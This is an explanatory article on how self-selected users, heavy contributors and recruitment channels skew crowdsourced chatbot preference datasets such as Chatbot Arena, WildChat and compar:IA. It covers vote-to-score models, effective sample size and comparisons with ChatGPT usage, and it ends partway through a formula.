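# Self-selected users, prompts and votes in crowdsourced chat preference datasets

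## How public chat sites produce preference data

A crowdsourced chat preference dataset contains conversations between members of the public and AI chatbots, along with the choices those people made between competing answers. Most open collections come from a few free websites. Visitors type whatever they like, read replies from one or two chatbots, and on some sites can click a button to mark the better reply. The operators keep the text and the clicks, and publish part of them. Researchers use the records to study what people ask of chatbots, to rank the chatbots and to train new ones. The same sites also produce chat logs that include no judgments of the answers.

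Visitors to a public chat site are self-selected, meaning they enter the dataset by their own choice and not through a sampling plan. A pollster, by contrast, draws names from a list that covers the population. How much self-selection matters depends on the target population, which is the people and uses that the dataset is meant to represent. A study of what happened on one website in 2023 needs no correction for it, because the visitors are the whole population. If the study is about what users of chat assistants want in general, the visitors are a sample with unknown odds of inclusion.

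### Free access in exchange for data

The fullest records of chatbot use belong to the companies that run the chatbots. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-CHAT-1M*, gave three reasons why outside researchers lacked comparable data. Hosting a chatbot cost more than most institutions could pay. The companies that could afford it did not share their users' queries, which they regarded as proprietary and useful to competitors. Universities that hosted open models struggled to attract users because commercial models were clearly better at the time.

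The alternative, paying people for their judgments, was expensive. *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023), from LMSYS, Zheng and colleagues' research group around the University of California, Berkeley, cites an outside estimate that Meta spent about 8 million dollars on human preference data for its Llama 2 model. Outsiders could not get the data. Paid datasets also tend to come from few people. Zheng and colleagues count 143 workers behind the 338,704 conversations in Anthropic's open dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments.

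In April 2023 LMSYS opened a free website where anyone could talk to a growing list of models without registering. It did not pay visitors, who accepted terms of use that let it publish their conversations in exchange for free access. By August the site offered 25 models and had used several thousand hours of computing on A100 data-centre chips. To keep people interested, LMSYS added an arena in which models competed and regularly published a ranking of the results, so the ranking also helped recruit users. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site received one or two thousand votes on an ordinary day, with spikes whenever a new model or an updated ranking appeared, which suggests that many visitors were following the news about models.

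For *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots on Hugging Face Spaces, a hosting service for machine-learning demonstrations. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other on GPT-4, which were more attractive than open models, and visitors could use both for free without an account. The researchers suspended the GPT-4 chatbot from July to October 2023 because of its cost. Visitors got one answer to each message and had nothing to vote on.

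Visitors consented in two steps. On an opening screen, the operators disclosed that they might collect visitors' messages, the replies, and technical details of their device and connection, use them for research and product development, and share or publish them. Visitors who agreed then had to confirm publication and sharing specifically in a second window before the chat box opened. This is more explicit than a line in the terms of use, but it also filters out some users, because someone who wants to summarise a confidential contract has good reason to click "Cancel".

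### One battle, from prompt to reveal

The basic unit on Chatbot Arena is the battle, a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. After the visitor accepts the terms, the site draws two models and hides their names. Chiang and colleagues designed the draw to favour pairs of similar strength, because another vote on such a pair gives the most information about which model is better. The site suggests no questions because its operators wanted varied prompts. The visitor writes a prompt, both models receive it, and their answers appear side by side.

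The visitor can now vote for either answer, or press "tie" or "both are bad". Anyone still undecided can send follow-up messages to both models and vote later. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Because a chatbot may reveal its identity, the operators use a keyword filter to drop conversations that mention a model such as Claude or a company such as OpenAI.

Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise votes over marks out of ten because thousands of strangers would never apply one grading scale consistently. But a vote records only which answer the user preferred, not how strongly or why, so a vote against a false answer looks the same in the data as a vote against a badly presented one.

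Arena (2025), the company that now runs the site, launched a new interface on 27 May 2025 that lets users continue the conversation after the reveal. The site draws a new pair of models and gives both the winning answer as context. After a tie or a "both are bad" vote, each new model instead receives the previous answer from its own side of the screen. About 70 percent of votes are the first in their session, and the longest session in the data ran to 118 votes. Arena counts only the first vote of each session when it describes its prompts and languages, so that people who vote many times do not dominate the figures, but it counts all votes when it computes the ranking. Adding the later votes lowered the scores of every Gemini model and raised that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Part of this shift came from the inherited context rather than from who was voting, since Gemini models did better in later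 rounds when the inherited answer came from another Gemini model.

Zheng and colleagues list three interfaces on the LMSYS site. A visitor could chat with a single model of their choice, enter an anonymous battle, or pick two models by name and watch them answer side by side. The group's release of a million conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M, includes data from all three.

LMSYS-Chat-1M contains no votes, although people often describe it as a million arena votes, so it is evidence of what people typed but cannot show which answers they preferred. The group had collected some votes but held them back until it could check their quality. The conversations also don't all come from battles. For one experiment, the paper uses a subset from the arena with votes attached, and that subset has only a little over 50,000 prompts. Vicuna-13B, the group's own demonstration model, accounts for 490,712 of the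 million conversations, far more than random pairing among 25 models would produce. Much of the dataset therefore comes from visitors who were simply using a chatbot.

### The datasets and their counts

In July 2023, when the arena was three months old, LMSYS released the first public set of votes. It had gathered about 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses by then, and it released 33,000 conversations with the vote for each. The dataset's description, LMSYS's *chatbot_arena_conversations*, dates the conversations to April to June 2023. The 2024 paper by Chiang and colleagues analysed some 240,000 votes and promised a public set of over 100,000, so its headline number counts the votes the operators held rather than those others could download. In July 2025 Arena released a set of about 140,000 votes on text conversations. Arena has also published the full history of its leaderboards,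 which includes the models' published standings but not the individual votes.

| Dataset | Collected | Conversations | Users (internet addresses) | Languages | Votes | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena Conversations | April–June 2023 | 33,000 | 13,383 | 96 | Yes | Zheng and colleagues |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | April–August 2023 | 1,000,000 | 210,479 | 154 | No | Zheng and colleagues |
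| WildChat-1M | April 2023–April 2024 | 1,039,785 | 204,736 | 68 | No | Zhao and colleagues |
| Votes in the 2024 Arena paper | April 2023–January 2024 | 243,329 | 90,051 | 149 | Yes | Chiang and colleagues |
| Arena 140k | April–July 2025 | about 140,000 | not given | over 100 | Yes | Arena |

Zhao and colleagues said they would keep the WildChat service open and add to the data. A later edition, WildChat-4.8M, contains roughly 4.8 million conversations. Like the first edition, it is a chat log without arena votes.

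Papers report different language counts for the same dataset. Zheng and colleagues count 154 languages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, while Zhao and colleagues count 65. Zheng and colleagues tagged each conversation with a detected language and counted the tags. Zhao and colleagues ran a different detector on each turn, and in their own data counted a language only if it appeared in more than 100 user prompts. They presumably applied the same rule to LMSYS-Chat-1M. Such a threshold removes languages that only a few people used, as well as languages that a detector wrongly finds in short or garbled messages. The two papers' counts differ in the same way for OpenAssistant, a dataset of crowdsourced conversations, which has 35 languages in one and 11 in the other. A language count is hard to interpret without its threshold, and the share of conversations in each language is a better measure of breadth.

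None of these sites required an account, so the papers' user counts are counts of internet addresses. Hundreds of people in an office or a university can share one address, and one person can appear under several. Zhao and colleagues saw addresses change mid-conversation and had to relax their matching rules to link the turns. The average of about five conversations per address in both million-conversation logs is therefore only a rough guide to how much each person contributed.

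The datasets also differ in what outsiders can check. WildChat includes country, state, browser details and hashed addresses (scrambled so that the same address always gives the same result), so a researcher can group conversations that probably share an author. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a conversation number, the model's name, the text, a language tag and a moderation tag, but no field that links conversations by the same visitor. The 2023 vote set includes an anonymised user number. For the 2025 votes, the main fields Arena lists include a session number but no user number.

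Smaller mismatches come from cleaning and bookkeeping. Zhao and colleagues assembled 1,054,528 conversations and reserved 14,743 for a benchmark, leaving the published 1,039,785, but the figure is 1,009,245 elsewhere in their paper. The Arena "140k" release has 136,000 rows on Hugging Face, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* has 128,287 items. These differences are too small to affect any argument about who is in the data.

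### Arena in 2026

Chatbot Arena, which began as a student project, was renamed LMArena and then Arena, and its founders formed Arena Intelligence Inc. in 2025, according to Arena's account of its history. By January 2026, LMArena reported 50 million votes on text, images, video, web development and search in *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. He also announced annualized revenue of $100 million, eight months after the company began selling to businesses. Constantin (2026) reported the revenue figure on 29 June 2026 in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

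Arena earns its income by evaluating models for AI labs and other firms. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes how the company turns users' feedback into detailed analyses of a model's performance, while individuals still use the site for free. The report also says that Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion. Visitors get the same exchange as in 2023, but the company now uses their votes to make a commercial product. Outsiders see only a small fraction of those votes, since the 2025 release amounts to less than 0.2% of what Arena had collected a year later.

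Arena's totals work out to roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations. This ratio understates how often people vote in battles, because the total also includes direct chats with one model, where there is nothing to vote on.

Angelopoulos compares Arena to a democracy and writes that "voting is the mechanism that allows us to represent people". But Arena has no equivalent of an election's roll of eligible voters, so no one can measure its turnout. Its founders claimed less in their own papers, where they described the users as mainly hobbyists and researchers.

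### From votes to scores

A pile of votes becomes a ranking through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. Each chatbot m has a score ξₘ, and the chance that it beats another chatbot m′ depends only on the difference between the two:

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\xi_{m'} - \xi_m}}$$

Equal scores give each model a 50 percent chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the stronger model a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88 percent. Fitting the scores means finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, so the operators must fix one model's score. In its 2025 analysis, Arena set Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an older open model, at 1,114 points on Arena's own scale and scored the other models relative to it.

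Chiang and colleagues correct for the fact that their site shows some pairs of models more often than others, which would tilt the scores towards the pairs shown most. They weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site drew that pair. A vote on a rarely shown pair therefore counts for more, and the result estimates what an even draw of pairs would have given. This works because the operators set the probabilities themselves. They do not know how likely different people were to visit the site, so they cannot correct for self-selection in the same way. The published margins of error cover random variation among visitors, but not any difference between visitors and everyone else.

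A reward model gives a numerical score to any answer to any prompt. Developers train it on preference data, usually by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to single answers rather than whole chatbots. They then use the scores to train a chatbot to give high-scoring answers, or to select among models and answers. A reward model extends the voters' taste, which the arena's ranking summarizes as one number per chatbot, to prompts and answers that no voter saw.

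### From the target population to a released record

Between the people a dataset is meant to represent and a line in the published file stand four steps, and people or records drop out at each. Take a kind of person u with a kind of request x, for example a retired teacher who wants help with a letter. The share of such records in the data follows from their share in the target population:

$$\text{data share}(u,x) \;\propto\; \text{target share}(u,x) \times P(\text{visits}) \times P(\text{types it there}) \times P(\text{votes}) \times P(\text{release})$$

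Each probability is specific to that kind of person and request, and is conditional on the earlier steps. The teacher has to come to the site, bring the letter there rather than to the assistant on her phone, and vote after reading the answers. The operators then have to keep the record and publish it, which depends on their filters and on which models they were showing. For a chat log such as WildChat, the product omits the voting step.

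Even if only one user in a million visited a site, the data would still mirror the population as long as every kind of user was equally likely to visit. Differences in these probabilities distort the data, and their effects multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that programming makes up 20 percent of requests in the target population, and that programmers are three times as likely as others to visit and twice as likely to bring a given request to the site. The ratio of programming to other requests is then 1:4 in the population but 6:4 in the data, so programming's share triples to 60 percent. Skews in opposite directions can also cancel, so the size of any one skew does not determine how distorted the final dataset is.

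A skewed mix of users or prompts changes a score only if the overrepresented groups vote differently from the rest. Suppose one style of answer wins 70 percent of votes on programming requests and 40 percent on everything else. If programming accounts for 20 percent of requests in the population, the style wins 46 percent of votes there and loses overall. If programming accounts for 60 percent of requests in the skewed data, the style wins 58 percent. If the style won equally often on both kinds of request, the skew would not change the result. Showing that arena scores mislead therefore requires evidence that unusual visitors or prompts lead to different votes, in addition to evidence that the visitors are unusual.

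Collecting more votes would not correct this error. Eighty million votes would narrow the margin of error around 58 percent to a tiny fraction of a point, but the right answer would still be 46. Weighting each record in inverse proportion to its chance of entering the dataset would correct the error, and Chiang and colleagues already apply this kind of weighting to pairs of models. The method requires all four probabilities, and some are harder to estimate than others. The operators know what they released. They also have the conversations that ended without a vote and could compare them with those that ended with one. To estimate what people type elsewhere, a researcher needs usage figures from the companies that run the large assistants. The first step, visiting the site, is the hardest to measure because people who never visited left no record, and the early sites did not ask visitors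 for their name, age or occupation.

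## Who uses the free chat sites, and in which languages

Most descriptions of who uses the free chat sites are guesses by the people who ran the sites. Outsiders can check parts of these guesses against records of location, language and repeat visits, but the records contain no information about a visitor's age, job, income or reason for visiting.

### What the operators say about their visitors

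In a paragraph on limitations, Chiang and colleagues "anticipate" that most of Chatbot Arena's users will be hobbyists and researchers. They had no survey to support this, although the spikes in votes after each new model are consistent with it.

Zhao and colleagues judged that most WildChat users were "likely" connected to IT because the chatbots were hosted on Hugging Face Spaces. People had also shared the link in several Reddit communities, whose members may therefore be overrepresented in the data. On the dataset's website, Ai2, the research institute behind WildChat, omits "likely" and writes that the host "predominantly attracts developers or individuals connected to the IT sector", but gives no further evidence for the stronger wording.

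Zhao and colleagues ran a classifier on a sample of their English conversations, and it labelled only 6.7 percent as coding. They had expected a crowd of IT workers to ask many coding questions. Either many visitors were not developers, or the developers came for other reasons.

LMSYS's successors have also published a count of users' countries for one part of Chatbot Arena, a tab they added in March 2025 for comparing chatbots that search the web (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Search Arena*). In seven weeks, 11,650 users from 136 countries held about two conversations each. Miroyan and colleagues warn that their data may still be demographically skewed, partly because many users do not vote.

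### Why people might choose a free site without accounts

For most of the period when Zhao and colleagues collected the first WildChat data, their site offered GPT-4 for free, while ChatGPT's own free version did not include it. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, a study of the stories people requested on WildChat, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) conjecture that this may have attracted people with low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to push the model towards explicit or prohibited content. They conjecture that some people may also have come because WildChat lacked the usage limits of an ordinary ChatGPT account.

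The idea about banned countries has the most support, because Zhao and colleagues matched each internet address to a country:

| Location of address | Share of WildChat |
|---|---|
| United States | 21.6% |
| Russia | 15.6% |
| China | 10.0% |
| Hong Kong | 4.6% |
| United Kingdom | 3.8% |
| Germany | 3.6% |
| France | 3.4% |
| Japan | 1.9% |
| Canada | 1.9% |

Russia, China and Hong Kong, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, account for 30 percent of WildChat. People there could easily get around the restriction by using a public web page that passed messages to OpenAI's models. The figures are approximate because they rely on IP addresses. A visitor in Shanghai who connects through a VPN server in Los Angeles counts as a US user.

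The site behind LMSYS-Chat-1M was also free and required no account, but Chinese and Russian make up only 5 percent of the dataset's turns (a turn is one message and its reply), against 25 percent in WildChat. Free, anonymous access alone therefore cannot explain WildChat's large Russian and Chinese shares. The choice of models may explain some of the difference. WildChat offered only OpenAI's models, while nearly half of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are with Vicuna, so someone shut out of ChatGPT had more reason to use WildChat. But a popular link on a Russian or Chinese forum would have had the same effect, and nobody has published figures on which websites the visitors came from.

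No direct evidence supports the idea about low incomes. A country's average income is weak evidence of the incomes of the people there who found a demonstration page on Hugging Face.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that anonymity attracts people who want to write things they would avoid on a site with registration. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05 percent of user turns in WildChat and 3.08 percent in a sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M, but neither dataset's site required an account, so comparing these rates does not test the suggestion. A test would need the rate on a service with accounts, measured with the same tool. Gupta and colleagues point out that recent usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic do not mention erotic content, so the companies' published categories do not include such a figure.

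Small groups of users sent some of the flagged material. Zhao and colleagues searched for well-known jailbreaks, which are texts written to trick a chatbot into ignoring its restrictions. One of these, a role-play prompt for explicit stories, appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, as counted by internet address, an average of about 18 times each.

### Languages, and what to compare them with

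Zhao and colleagues ran the same language detector on their own data and on three other collections, so the language shares are comparable across all four, unlike the language counts published with each dataset. One of the three others, ShareGPT, consists of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to post on a public website.

| Share of turns | English | Chinese | Russian | Spanish | French | German | Other |
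|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 92.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 4.9% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 78.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| OpenAssistant | 56.0% | 4.1% | 10.3% | 17.6% | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| WildChat | 52.9% | 13.4% | 11.6% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 1.3% | 14.7% |

All four collections depend on volunteers who found them online, but their English shares differ by 40 percentage points. How self-selection skews the data therefore depends on what each site offered, who publicised it and in which language.

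The language mix can also vary within one site. Chiang and colleagues found that 77 percent of arena conversations up to January 2024 were in English, 5 percent in Chinese, and less than 2 percent in any other language, Russian included. In Search Arena in spring 2025, Miroyan and colleagues counted 58.3 percent English, 11.8 percent Russian and 7.0 percent Chinese. The arena's audience may have become more international between the two counts, or the search tab may have attracted different users than the main page did, but two counts are not enough to tell which.

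Whether 78 percent English is too much depends on the target population. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) compares 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M with estimates of the languages that internet users speak. English accounted for 76.3 percent of the conversations but 25.9 percent of internet users, while Chinese accounted for 1.8 percent of the conversations and 19.4 percent of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared in one conversation each. These gaps are too large to be explained by the small sample.

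However, internet users and users of chat assistants are different populations, and many people who speak another language at home write to chatbots in English. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains no votes, so the audit's sample cannot support its conclusion that Arena ranks models by what English-speaking early adopters prefer. The sample does show that a developer who trains on this dataset will see almost no Arabic or Hindi.

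Users of commercial assistants are a closer comparison, and researchers know much more about them. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, estimates that about 10 percent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025. Early users were disproportionately male. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose names could be classified, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37 percent in January 2024 to 52 percent in July 2025. Quartz reported that adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages from people who had given their age. Adoption grew faster in poorer countries than in rich ones, and Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that usage in Brazil and the United States no longer differed much.

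LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat contain no information on age or sex, so they allow direct comparison only by country and, roughly, by language. The largest visible gap is for India. It had 100 million of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, according to TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI’s Second-Largest Market*. That is one user in eight, more than in any country except the United States. Yet India is not among the nine places Zhao and colleagues list for WildChat, the smallest of which accounts for 1.9 percent. Some of the gap reflects timing, because the ChatGPT figure is much more recent. A missing country can also skew the data on other traits, such as age. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* describes Indian users as noticeably younger than the global average.

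OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* classifies users by the language of most of their messages and charts each language relative to its own share in July 2023. The chart therefore shows which languages' shares have grown, but not how large those shares are.

ChatGPT's users imperfectly represent all users of chat assistants. OpenAI excludes countries where it does not operate, and almost a third of WildChat came from three such places. WildChat has far too many Russian and Chinese speakers compared with ChatGPT's user base, but it may have too few Chinese speakers if the target population also includes people who use Russian and Chinese chatbots.

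### Heavy users and the effective sample size

A dataset whose users come from the right countries can still depend on very few people. Gupta and colleagues used a language model to find requests for fiction in the 573,453 English conversations of the first large WildChat release. About 34 percent of the conversations contained such requests, and 2 percent of the users who made them produced more than 80 percent of the fiction conversations. Some of these heavy users asked for versions of one story for weeks or months. One user returned to the same time-travel plot in more than 30 conversations.

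When Gupta and colleagues kept one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34 percent to 7.1 percent. Counting every conversation suits a company that wants to know how its servers are used, since heavy users account for more of that use, while counting each person once is better for measuring how common an interest is among users. The same choice arises with preference data, because a model trained on every record learns mostly from the people who contributed the most records.

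Concentration also makes estimates less certain, even when counting conversations is the right choice. Suppose that user *i* contributes *nᵢ* conversations and that all of one person's conversations are alike. The average over conversations is then an average over people, with weights proportional to *nᵢ*. If people vary with variance σ², the variance of that average is

$$\sigma^2 \, \frac{\sum n_i^2}{\left(\sum n_i\right)^2}$$

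An average over *N* people with equal weights has variance σ²/*N*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of equally active users who would provide the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum n_i\right)^2}{\sum n_i^2}$$

If 990 users have 5 conversations each and 10 users have 5,000 each, the ten heavy users write 91 percent of the 54,950 conversations. The effective sample size is the square of the total (about 3.02 billion) divided by the sum of the squares of each user's conversation count (about 250 million), or about 12. A researcher who treated the conversations as independent would report a 95 percent margin of error of at most 0.4 percentage points on any share, but with an effective sample size of 12 the margin is up to 28 points.

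Keeping only 5 conversations from each user would discard 91 percent of the records but raise the effective sample size from 12 to 1,000.

Real people do not write the same thing every time, which softens the result. Let ρ be the correlation between two conversations by the same user, from 0 for no resemblance to 1 for complete resemblance. The number of independent conversations that would give the same precision is then

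$$\frac{\sum n_i}{1 + \rho\left(\frac{\sum n_i^2}{\sum n_i} - 1\right)}$$

The example again gives 12 when ρ = 1. With a weak resemblance of ρ = 0.1, it gives about 120, which is still only about 0.2% of 54,950.

Gupta and colleagues put the number of users in the WildChat fiction data at about 10,000, so 2 percent is roughly 200 people, who averaged about 775 conversations each. If those 200 had been equally active, the effective sample size for the 195,271 fiction conversations would be only about 315, and it is lower if some were more active than others.

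Commercial assistants have heavy users too. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later study with the same main title as the working paper on ChatGPT, collected complete ChatGPT histories from people recruited in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The middle half of participants had between 15 and 193 conversations, so even some fairly typical users had more than ten times as many as others. The participants came from an online platform for paid tasks and may use chatbots more than other people in their countries, but the study still shows that heavy use is not limited to free sites. It is unknown whether the top 2 percent dominate a commercial service as much as they dominate WildChat's fiction.

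### Why a hashed address is not a person

All these calculations need a count of conversations per person, but WildChat provides only hashed IP addresses. When one person uses several addresses, the dataset appears to have more users, and heavy users seem less active than they are. Addresses shared by many people have the opposite effect.

Researchers have tried to correct both errors, but the corrections can introduce new ones. To avoid counting one person as several users, Gupta and colleagues merged addresses from the same state or region that had sent very similar prompts of more than 30 characters. This reduced 12,947 addresses to 10,082 estimated users, 22 percent fewer. They warn that the method can wrongly merge different people who pasted the same popular template.

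To deal with shared addresses in WildChat-4.8M, the later and larger edition, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) removed any address linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and any address with more than 161 conversations. They chose 161 because it was the highest conversation count that at least ten addresses had in common. The two rules removed 3,099 addresses, fewer than 0.2 percent of the total, and 677,000 conversations, about a fifth of the total.

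Some of those addresses must have belonged to offices and universities, but the limit of 161 also removes individual enthusiasts. Gupta and colleagues' heaviest fiction users would exceed it several times over unless they spread their conversations across many addresses. Hicke and Tomlinson's cleaned data therefore understates how concentrated the original was.

### WildChat compared with Bing Copilot

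Hicke and Tomlinson made this cleaned dataset to compare WildChat with Bing Copilot, the mainstream chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. Because Tomlinson works at Microsoft, they had access to Copilot conversations from January to September 2024. They used only conversations from the English-language interface. To follow people from when they started using Copilot, they excluded everyone who appeared in the first three months, assuming that most of the remaining users were new.

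Hicke and Tomlinson drew two samples from the remaining users. To describe the service as a whole, they took about 1,000 random conversations from each day, 175,061 in total. To describe individuals, they selected about 250 users active on one day, 250 active on two days, and so on up to 50 or more, and kept all of their conversations. This gave 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. A simple random sample would have contained very few frequent users, because most people visit only once or twice. They classed users as low-activity (1–10 active days), middle-activity (11–25) or high-activity (26 or more).

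Before comparing the two services, Hicke and Tomlinson had to deal with traffic on WildChat that did not look like conversation. From September 2024, the numbers of conversations and addresses spiked enormously. Many of the new records began with identical instructions, as if a program had sent them. Hicke and Tomlinson counted a conversation as templated if at least 100 conversations shared its first 500 characters. They found 774 templates, and the conversations that used them made up 39 percent of the dataset.

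The most common prompt, which appeared 200,698 times, was an instruction to play a character in a group chat for an online game. Others were requests to check whether a text was a job advertisement, reformat recipe ingredients or produce question-and-answer pairs in Vietnamese. Developers had apparently connected their own software to the chat service to use GPT for free.

This traffic also makes the count of users less reliable. Even without the suspicious addresses, WildChat-4.8M had 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 addresses, or 1.4 per address, compared with about five in the first edition. The share of conversations from returning addresses dropped when the templates appeared, so the lower ratio may not mean that more casual visitors came. One program sending its requests through thousands of addresses would produce this pattern, although Hicke and Tomlinson do not identify a cause.

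Filtering out the templates more than halved the spikes but left the numbers abnormally high. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore based their main comparison on conversations from before September 2024. They kept the earlier templates and confirmed that removing them made little difference to the trends.

They then used a language model to label each conversation by purpose and subject. They compared the mix of labels in the two services using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ.

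| WildChat compared with | Difference in purpose | Difference in subject |
|---|---|---|
| Low-activity Copilot users | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| High-activity Copilot users | 0.26 | 0.19 |

WildChat users resemble the most active Copilot users more than the least active ones, but match neither group closely. A few people with thousands of conversations cannot explain the difference, because Hicke and Tomlinson had removed the addresses with the most traffic, and even low-activity WildChat users wrote about programming almost three times as often as low-activity Copilot users. From the first visit, the site attracted either a different kind of person or the same kind of person with different requests.

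The study also suggests that the skew will not shrink over time. Frequent Copilot users already differed from occasional ones in their earliest conversations, and individuals changed little as they gained experience. The service as a whole changed about three times as much as individual users did, because later arrivals had different habits. If the same is true of WildChat, its data will not resemble ordinary use unless different people start to visit. Stable habits also mean that one person's conversations resemble each other, which raises ρ in the formula above and lowers the effective sample size.

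Copilot users are clearly atypical in one respect, which limits how far this comparison generalizes. Copilot sits next to a search box, and 62 percent of its tasks at the start of the study were simple factual lookups, so part of the gap reflects what people expect from a search engine. The Copilot sample also excludes other interface languages, while the WildChat data covers all languages and a longer period. Hicke and Tomlinson show that WildChat is a poor substitute for Copilot's logs. They have weaker evidence that it misrepresents chatbot use in general, although they recommend caution there too.

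### How recruitment shaped compar:IA's audience

The French government runs an arena with nearly the same design as Chatbot Arena but very different users. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the site, which the Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate opened in October 2024 to collect French prompts and votes. Its first version used LMSYS's code. Visitors need no account, tick a box to agree to the reuse of their data, and compare two unnamed models. By February 2026 the site had recorded more than 300,000 visitors, 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes.

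French makes up 89.1 percent of the prompts in compar:IA and English 8.6 percent. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, French accounts for about 1.5 percent. compar:IA's site was in a different language, and its operators looked for users in different places. The gap is not due to the software, because compar:IA accepts prompts in any language.

Schools and universities use compar:IA widely, often in classrooms, and more than 1,400 people have registered to lead workshops in which a group discusses the models' answers. PIX, a national platform for learning and certifying digital skills, has built the site into its course on AI. The operators expect more than 1.5 million students to use the site through PIX in 2026, five times the number of visitors it had received since its launch.

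Natural science and technology make up 17.7 percent of the topic labels, education 14.3 percent and business 10.1 percent. Termignon and colleagues suspect that use in schools has inflated the share for education. They also worry that the site's publicity encourages visitors to test the models on French language and culture more often than they would in daily life.

Elsewhere in the paper they argue that the data record spontaneous public engagement because the site offers no pay, rankings or badges. The classroom use complicates that claim, because a student who opens the site for a course exercise has not chosen to visit in the way a hobbyist has. The teacher or course designer made that choice, and a change in the PIX curriculum could alter the data more than any change in public interest.

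The site does not ask for age, occupation, education or location. Termignon and colleagues left these questions out to protect privacy and make it easy to take part. They acknowledge that, without this information, they cannot weight the votes to match the French population or check whether different groups prefer different models. They believe that people already interested in AI or digital tools are overrepresented among their users, and that outreach through schools and institutions reinforces this. They also expect professional requests to be underrepresented, because visitors know that the site may publish what they type. Law and health each make up less than 4 percent of the topic labels.

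## What people ask on these sites

Unusual users may still make ordinary requests. A developer on a free chat site, for example, may want help with a cover letter. To find out whether the requests are skewed too, a researcher has to sort conversations from a free site and a mainstream assistant into the same categories and compare them.

### A comparison with ChatGPT in 23 categories

Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *How2Everything* while building a test of step-by-step instructions, because they wanted to know how often people ask chatbots for them. OpenAI's 2025 working paper *How People Use ChatGPT* had already sorted ChatGPT conversations into 23 kinds of request, and Chang and colleagues applied the same classification rules to LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat-4.8M. The table orders the kinds of request from most overrepresented to most underrepresented in LMSYS-Chat-1M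 relative to ChatGPT.

| Kind of request (% of conversations) | ChatGPT | LMSYS-Chat-1M | WildChat-4.8M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer programming | 4.2 | 13.2 | 8.8 |
| Writing fiction | 1.4 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Questions about the model | 0.4 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Writing an argument or summary | 3.6 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Greetings and chitchat | 2.0 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Games and role play | 0.4 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Data analysis | 0.4 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
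| Mathematical calculation | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Cooking and recipes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Analysing an image | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Personal writing or communication | 8.0 | 7.4 | 4.0 |
| Creative ideas | 3.9 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| Creating or finding other media | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Other or unknown | 4.1 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Products to buy | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
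| How-to advice | 8.5 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 |
| Translation | 4.5 | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| Creating an image | 4.2 | 0.6 | 6.1 |
| Editing or critique of a supplied text | 10.6 | 6.5 | 13.2 |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 5.7 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Specific information | 18.3 | 13.5 | 8.7 |

Programming is three times as common in LMSYS-Chat-1M as in ChatGPT, and twice as common in WildChat. Fiction is four to five times as common on these free sites as in ChatGPT. Health and self-care are less common, with a quarter of ChatGPT's share in LMSYS-Chat-1M and a fifth in WildChat. Questions about the model itself are almost twelve times as common in LMSYS-Chat-1M as in ChatGPT.

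The total variation distance combines these gaps into one number. If *pₖ* is the share of category *k* in ChatGPT and *qₖ* its share in the other dataset, the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$d = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{23} |p_k - q_k|$$

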